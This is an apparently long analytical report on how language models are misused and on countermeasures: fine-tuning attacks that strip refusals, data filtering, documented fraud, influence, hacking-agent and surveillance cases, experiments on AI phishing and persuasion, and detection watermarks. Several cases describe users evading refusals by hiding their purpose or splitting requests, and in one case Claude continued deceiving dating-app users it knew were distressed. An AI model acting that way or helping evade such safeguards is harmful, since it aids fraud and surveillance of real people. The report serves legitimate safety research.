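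The risk grows as these models become more capable. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that is right, safeguards that work only on closed models may delay some kinds of misuse by only months.

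Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for instance by simulating tampering during safety training. Hossain and colleagues found that these defences mostly failed. One called TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack it also reduced the model's score on a knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format.

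The defences did better against weaker attacks. A carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 after a short attack with little harmful data. Against a full-strength attack, every version tuned this way still scored at least 0.82. This gap helps explain why published claims have been so optimistic. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while the best defences lasted only several hundred in independent tests.

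### Keeping knowledge out of the model

If fine-tuning can bring back whatever a model has learned, a developer can try to keep it from ever learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of them. The strictest version removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

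The models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the later safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information, as it would if the model could search the web. Safeguards added after pre-training helped in that case, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

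Removing whole documents also throws away harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

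These figures describe what a model knows before anyone tampers with it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text an attacker needs to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one. They also tested an addition to document filtering, in which the developer regularly interrupts pre-training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives the amount in millions of tokens.

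| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppressing knowledge during pre-training resisted the attack much better than unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, and this advantage grew with model size. But the attack would still take little training, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pre-train the larger model.

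Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million tokens is hard to reconcile with the 300 million that O'Brien's models withstood. The two studies used models of different sizes and measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, and this probably improves quickly as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues used questions about specialised facts, which a model has to learn one by one. For an attacker who needs those facts, O'Brien's test seems closer to the real task.

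*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which confines unwanted knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can then remove. Models treated this way recovered the knowledge slowly when retrained, even compared with models of the same general ability trained on filtered data.

All of these methods work only if the harmful use requires knowledge that the developer can separate from other knowledge. They can't do much to prevent phishing emails, which take little more than ordinary writing skill.

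## What malicious users have done with language models

In the documented cases, malicious users opened an account under a false name, or stole access to someone else's, and used an ordinary model. They rarely tampered with the model itself. The public knows about these cases mainly because the companies that run the models investigate suspicious accounts, close them and publish some of what they find.

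The fullest record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations involving fraud, influence campaigns, hacking, surveillance, conventional weapons and biology that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic also reports that rival developers secretly trained their own models on answers from its model Claude, but that is closer to copying a product than to using it against people.

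### Fraud

In April 2026 Anthropic found that an app studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three in four profiles, although the apps told users that everyone was human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented people talked with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users had a limited allowance of messages and paid for more. Anthropic does not say how much money they lost.

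The other profiles belonged to gig workers, who made video calls and followed users on social media so that anyone with doubts would meet a real person. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to send. Claude therefore handled most of the conversations, while people designed the deception.

Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed that the studio was deceiving users for money. In a few cases, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

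Other fraudsters have used models in scams they were already running. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to work faster and make fewer mistakes. In August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet. They used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams.

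### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. A French advertising agency, for example, used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles, but most of them got little response from real people.

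Anthropic rates the reach of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, where the content stayed within a single community on one platform, to Category Six. Of the eight operations it rated, one was in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

The operation in Category Four worked through a radio station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator gave Claude topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and social media posts. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources. The station had existed since 2017, so the operation already had an audience.

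A Russian campaign in Latin America, one of two covered in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), also relied on people for its reach. It ran a fake research centre and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees seem to have done much of the published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used it to write internal reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI put the campaign in Category Five, a higher category than any campaign it had stopped before.

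OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work and an index that made Russia look good. Despite this elaborate front, the think tank appears to have reached relatively few people.

### What hackers ask for

There are statistics on hacking as well as individual cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The table shows some of the results.

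| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Building attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines in a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these hackers used Claude to prepare an attack. Few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network, where conditions change and a mistake can alert the defenders.

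Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers, including less skilled ones, now use AI during live break-ins. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

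The rise in risk is less certain than it looks, partly because better detection may have contributed to it, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The mix of techniques also changed much less than the scores did. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Use of Claude to build attack tools fell by 12%, and use of it to find accounts in a compromised system rose by 8.9%. Shifts of that size seem unlikely to explain the whole rise. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was harmed, because the score counts possible damage.

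### From writing code to running the attack

Criminals and spies have moved from using language models to draft phishing emails and malware towards using AI agents, which can do more of the remaining work. In an agent, a program gives the model tools, such as a command line, and feeds the results back to it so that it can choose the next step.

In late 2025 Google reported the first malware it had found that calls a language model while running, for instance to write new code or disguise itself, and said the technique was still at an early stage. That November Anthropic described a spying campaign in which its programming agent, Claude Code, searched for weaknesses, broke in, moved through networks and stole data. Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more. They attributed the danger to how the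 attackers had set up the agent to link one stage of the attack to the next.

By May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale. According to CyberInsider, Google found later that year that one criminal had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker with political aims used Claude to attack 42 targets, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Agents searched for weaknesses, reviewed code and checked findings from different models. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the targets and stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members. The hacker then combined the stolen data with earlier leaks to build a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look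 up people connected with the targeted political movement by name.

A Russian spying operation used AI agents to keep its malware hidden. The agents monitored whether security products detected the malware, and rebuilt it until they no longer did. People mostly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

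In November 2026 Google announced what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the tools worked quickly but left plenty of traces for investigators. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as fully automated, since Anthropic had already described agents that attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision.

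In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A person directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins, so more automation doesn't always mean more damage. The operations exploited familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, with less labour, and none depended on an entirely new kind of attack.

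### Surveillance

Governments and their contractors have used Claude for programming and analysis. In Mali, a single consultant used it to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards, and can produce a report on the user of any phone number. The consultant had the warrant check removed from that feature. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not stop the platform, because it runs on the customer's own computers with a local language model.

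An operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to look for people in Syria who might be persuaded to inform on Uyghur armed units. The operator had already collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Claude sorted the messages and profiled people who might be vulnerable, for example because they were short of money or separated from their families. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator didn't speak, and translated the replies. Claude refused several requests for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

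Refusals depended heavily on how much of their purpose users revealed. Claude refused when two Iranian security units openly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software. Another Iranian user was refused on nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, then had more success by splitting the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development.

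### Weapons and biology

A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid the purpose of its work and spread it over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. In this and three other cases of weapons development, the people involved already had the hardware and knew how to use it.

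Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the working scientists in its five biology cases meant harm, so the cases are better evidence of people evading safeguards than of people attempting an attack. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. The request came through a platform that gave researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had designed it to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse.

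Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Filters on the stronger models limited this researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, and Anthropic judges that these models mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. Claude helped much more with a grant application for research on another family of viruses, because the application's stated aim was to weaken the virus. A newer model wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments.

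*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) treats the first major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI as a future event. It makes nine testable predictions about how such a cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen.

### Criminal chatbots and stolen access

Criminals can also buy chatbots that other criminals advertise. WormGPT ran on an open-weight model. A later service, Xanthorox, was advertised as having its own model, but Google found in February 2026 that it relied on jailbroken commercial models. Such a product can therefore be little more than a way to reach a well-known chatbot, and it may stop working if the company behind that chatbot notices.

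Some sellers also cheat their customers. One group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model. It also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers.

Criminals run a large trade in stolen access of this kind, especially in API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model and charge the key's owner. A thief can sell a key or use it to run attacks, and the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. The French-speaking hacktivist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen keys. A service advertised on a criminal forum is therefore weak evidence of a new capability, and counting such services would miss people who steal a key instead.

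### What the companies can't see

A company sees what people do with its own models and little of what happens elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users seldom stick to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. The dating app studio used at least three. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't appear in these records. Anthropic also loses sight of an influence operation once its content is online and relies on outside research to judge its reach. Even then, a count of views or shares doesn't show whether readers believed the content.

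The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. The 832 hacking accounts were also a selection, because Guru and colleagues needed enough detail about each one to classify its techniques. The finding that 69% used Claude to build attack tools therefore applies only to detected, well-documented accounts. It is weak evidence about hackers in general and does not measure how common misuse is among all users.

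Some of the figures come from the offenders. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views, a count Anthropic could not verify. Such a company has a reason to exaggerate its success, since it needs to impress clients.

AI companies also have a stake in their threat reports, which can make them look vigilant and their models look powerful. Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of copying, it found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, during the reporting period. Their stronger safeguards may partly explain this, but Mythos was also not available to the general public.

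Outside evidence supports parts of the record. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on a method the Russian spying operation used to attack hotel guests. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip about the radio station and independently confirmed who was involved. This evidence makes it much less likely that the companies have misunderstood the operations, but outsiders still can't check most of what the models did.

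### How much difference the model made

Uplift is how much more a malicious user achieves with a model than with other available tools:

uplift = result with the model − result with the best alternative

Measuring how much a language model helped malicious users requires comparing what they did with it to what they would have done without it. A case report describes only what they did with the model, so investigators have to guess the rest. An experiment could give the same task to two similar groups and let only one of them use the model, but a record of a crime has no comparison group.

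Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. This definition doesn't account for people using another company's model instead. When Claude refused to help with the virus research, the platform could send the request to a competitor's model. Researchers on such a platform might gain a lot from Claude compared with having no AI, but very little compared with using the competitor's model.

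In Mali, one consultant did work that would normally take a team of engineers, which suggests that Claude greatly increased what the consultant could do. But an intelligence service can hire engineers or buy a finished system, and Anthropic's report includes a case involving a commercial surveillance vendor. Claude may have made the platform cheaper or quicker to build, but the service might have obtained one without it.

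Anthropic comes closer to a before-and-after comparison in its account of a Chinese unit that monitored religious groups. It says the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, but it gives no figure for the earlier teams' output.

Anthropic argues that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that a handful of people can now run operations that once took huge numbers of spies, engineers or hackers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, assumes in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker now uses AI in some way and has benefited from it.

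The cases support the claim about numbers better than the claim about skill. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for unknown software flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. The weapons developers also had expertise. But Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so some less skilled users scored highly. The operator who recruited in Arabic without speaking it also gained an ability, though an interpreter could have provided it.

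OpenAI reported in October 2025 that malicious users were adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". That description now looks out of date for hacking, because several groups in Anthropic's report had built their operations around agents. It still fits most influence operations, which could publish more than people wanted to read even without AI.

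## How well machine-written text deceives and persuades people

Controlled experiments can measure what records of misuse seldom show, which is whether machine-written text changes what people think or do.

### Who clicks on a phishing email

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts at spear phishing, or phishing tailored to the recipient. The 101 participants, recruited mainly around universities, had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know that these would imitate phishing. Software built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up each person online and wrote to them. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked on the link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% for model-written emails that a person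 had checked and 12% for ordinary spam. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changed its rate by about four percentage points, and the true rates could differ a lot despite the tie. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the model wrote a different one for each person. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can match an expert who tailors every email.

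Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, made that comparison on 7,741 employees of a German university. The emails were part of the university's compulsory security training. The staff knew training was under way but did not consent individually and could not opt out. The team generated the tailored emails with open-weight models on its own hardware.

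| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from a template | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by a model | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the model's tailored emails, as a share of emails sent rather than delivered, and conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because everyone who got a tailored email had some information about them online, while most of those who got a generic one did not. In smaller control groups of people who did have information online, about 7% clicked on the model's generic email and 5% on the template. Compared with these groups, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

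Giving the models more information about a recipient didn't make their emails more effective. The third of recipients with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the tailored emails, compared with over 12% for the rest. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details that made an email personal. A security researcher who had the same information and spent seven minutes on each email did more than twice as well as the models. Stronger models might close some of that gap.

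These rates could be too low for other workplaces because the staff had been warned. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, so the rates don't account for emails a filter would block. This may make little difference, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the team tested it.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 model-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked on at least one. No volunteer received a human-written email, so the test can't show whether using a model made a difference. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers rated model-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails, especially when the model-written emails were well personalised. But people rating emails in a survey pay closer attention than people clearing an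 inbox.

### From a click to a loss

A click costs the recipient nothing by itself. The thief still has to obtain a password or a payment, and none of these experiments tested that step. Heiding and colleagues estimated it instead. In simplified form, an attacker's expected profit per email is

profit = m × p × q − (w × t + C)

where m is the payoff from a successful theft, p the chance of a click, and q the chance that a click leads to a payoff. The attacker spends time t on each email at an hourly wage w, and C covers computing and sending. Heiding and colleagues took m = $136 from an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q, so they borrowed 2.35% from marketing, where it is a typical share of clicks that end in a sale.

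An expert's email takes half an hour to write, which costs about $17.28 at the average American wage, and brings in an expected $1.73. A model's email takes about a minute of someone's time, costs 63 cents in total and brings in an expected $1.72. By these figures, an expert's email breaks even only if a successful theft yields about $1,360, compared with about $50 for a model's email. The main economic reason to worry about tailored fraud is that cheap messages make many more people worth targeting. When each message took an expert's time, only rich or important people were worth the effort.

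The exact figures depend on guesses. If q is 0.6%, the lowest rate in the marketing data, the model's emails also lose money at American wages. With Czybik's click rate of 10.4%, a model's email would bring in 33 cents, which is less than it would cost at American wages but more than the cost of about 14 cents at the average Russian wage. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, which could be most of the work.

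Models might take over that work too. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 61% of the 1,200 conversations, and each payment cost about 2.5 cents to obtain. Because models also played the buyers, the test shows that many models will do the job at little cost, but not how many people would pay.

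In a small test described in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week, not knowing that one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). The human partners had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with both partners every day, whereas a real fraudster first has to find someone who replies.

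The same study includes interviews with insiders from romance scams, who said that senior specialists take over when it is time to extract the money. All 34 who were asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. The dating apps that Anthropic found in 2026, where Claude played most of the profiles, suggest that this is changing.

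### False news and propaganda

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani asked 697 people to judge whether short posts on subjects such as vaccines and climate change were true. Participants were slightly worse at spotting false posts written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, than false posts written by people, but they were better at recognising its accurate posts as true, which suggests that GPT-3 wrote more clearly. The test doesn't show whether people scrolling through a social network would stop to read the posts.

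In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles from real covert campaigns with versions written by GPT-3, using more than 8,000 American participants. Among those who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Even a model as old as GPT-3 could therefore replace most of a propagandist's writing with little loss of effect, at least on people questioned straight after reading.

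According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, later studies found that models could match human experts at writing persuasive text. Models can also reply to readers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved readers' political views by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with the same model moved them 3 to 3.6 points more than the message did.

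### Political conversations

That comparison was part of a set of experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted views 11.8 points more than the control.

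*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had a record of persuading others. The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared in advance, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group persuaded participants, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

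| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No human persuader did better than the models' average.

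Written chat suits a model better than a canvasser, who usually talks to people, so the result doesn't show that a model would be more persuasive on a doorstep. In a further experiment with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, while one with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

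Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, so a campaign could benefit from a model even if it changes nobody's mind. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not carry over to more demanding actions.

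### What makes a model persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, larger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Further training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found differences between developers, with xAI's Grok 4 the least persuasive of four leading models.

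Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind, then had it pick the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A propagandist with the skill to do this could therefore use an open-weight model and avoid the companies' safeguards.

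Telling the model about the person added only 0.4 points on average. Tailoring helped much more in Czybik's phishing experiment, probably because people need a reason to trust an unexpected email, whereas a political argument can be much the same for everyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that other studies of personalised persuasion have had conflicting results.

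The best explanation for the models' success is that they make many factual claims. Models told to give facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. In the 2026 contest with debaters, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

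Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In 2026, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. Someone who wants to spread falsehoods therefore loses little by using an inaccurate model, at least in a conversation where nobody checks the claims.

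Most of the persuasive effect fades. One month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Any lasting effect suggests that participants hadn't just been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But a propagandist would still have to repeat the conversation or hold it shortly before a vote.

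### Getting people to read it

Participants in these experiments were paid and read what the researchers gave them, whereas real propagandists must first get people's attention. Critics argue that such experiments therefore exaggerate the danger, and that propagandists were never short of text. The French agency in Anthropic's report had thousands of articles, but the fake accounts promoting them mostly got little response from real people.

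Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this objection with a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for their own purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The other users had an unaltered chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

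Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden arguments would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

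Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never came across the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People also answered the survey right after the open conversation, while the effects of some hidden arguments had had weeks to fade. Among people for whom the last chance to insert an argument came within a day of the survey, the effect was 0.099.

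Even the restrained version hurt the chatbot's owner, because users in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily change its users' politics without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about influence operations, which can contact people directly and don't need to keep customers.

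Those who take the danger more seriously reply that language models make it cheaper for propagandists to hold conversations with people. Conversation persuades better than an article, but until recently every conversation needed a person to conduct it. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. These conversations cost a few cents each, so an operator can afford to message many voters even if most don't answer.

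That reply has limits, because the total effect depends on how many people are reached as well as how much each one changes. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation as effective as Velez's open one, the overall result would shift by about 0.2 percentage points, and by less as the effect faded. That could decide only a very close election. People may also learn to resist. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation helped people do so, although in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

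The objection about attention is weaker for fraud. A phishing email arrives whether or not the recipient wants it, and a thief who sends thousands can make money from a handful of replies. One stolen account may let an attacker into an organisation's network, so even the 4% click rate of Czybik's generic emails would be enough.

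## Recognising machine-written text

A detector is a program that tries to classify texts as written by a human or a machine. With a reliable detector, mail services could stop model-written fraud, social networks could remove automated propaganda, and teachers could catch students who hand in a chatbot's essay. But because a detector is a text classifier, people can fool it much as they fool a spam filter.

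### Trained classifiers and statistical tests

A developer can train a classifier on texts by people and by language models, so that it learns patterns typical of the models' writing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions two that detection software may pick up: frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". But a new model's writing may have different patterns. OpenAI built a classifier of this kind and, as Information Age reports, shelved it in 2023.

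A statistical test needs no examples of machine-written text. It runs the text through a language model and measures how predictable each word was:

score = (1/T) Σ log P(word | the words before it)

where T is the number of words. Language models choose likely words more often than people do, so a high score points to a machine. The weakness is that some people also write predictably. A test called DetectGPT therefore changes a few words and checks how far the text's probability falls, since changes tend to hurt machine-written text more. Another, Binoculars, uses two models and divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. This allows for subjects on which any writer would be hard to predict.

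### The arithmetic of a watermark

The company that runs a model can also make the model's text easier to recognise by hiding a pattern in its choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model picks each word (strictly, each token), a program uses the previous word and a secret rule to mark a share γ of the vocabulary as favoured, apparently at random. It then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for each favoured word. Setting δ = 2 multiplies a favoured word's odds against an unfavoured one by about 7.4.

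When several words would fit, the model now usually picks one that the rule favours. The text still makes sense because when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", that word remains by far the most likely even if the rule doesn't favour it.

Anyone who knows the rule can work out which words it favoured from the text alone, without running the model. A writer who doesn't know the rule will use favoured words about γ of the time. If G of the T words are favoured, the evidence for a watermark is

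z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the surplus of favoured words, measured in standard deviations. Take a text of 200 words with γ = 0.5. Unmarked text would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the text contains 140, z is 5.7, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million unmarked texts. If someone rewords the text and only 115 favoured words are left, z is 2.1. About 2% of unmarked texts would score that high, so the evidence is weak. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which in theory wrongly flags 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

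Replacing one word disturbs two places in the pattern, because the next word's list depends on it. Even so, someone who replaced words at random without knowing the rule would have to change about 39% of them to reduce the count of favoured words from 140 to 115. Longer texts are also easier to detect. An 800-word text with the same share of favoured words as the reworded one (57.5%) would have a z of 4.2, and the detector would flag it.

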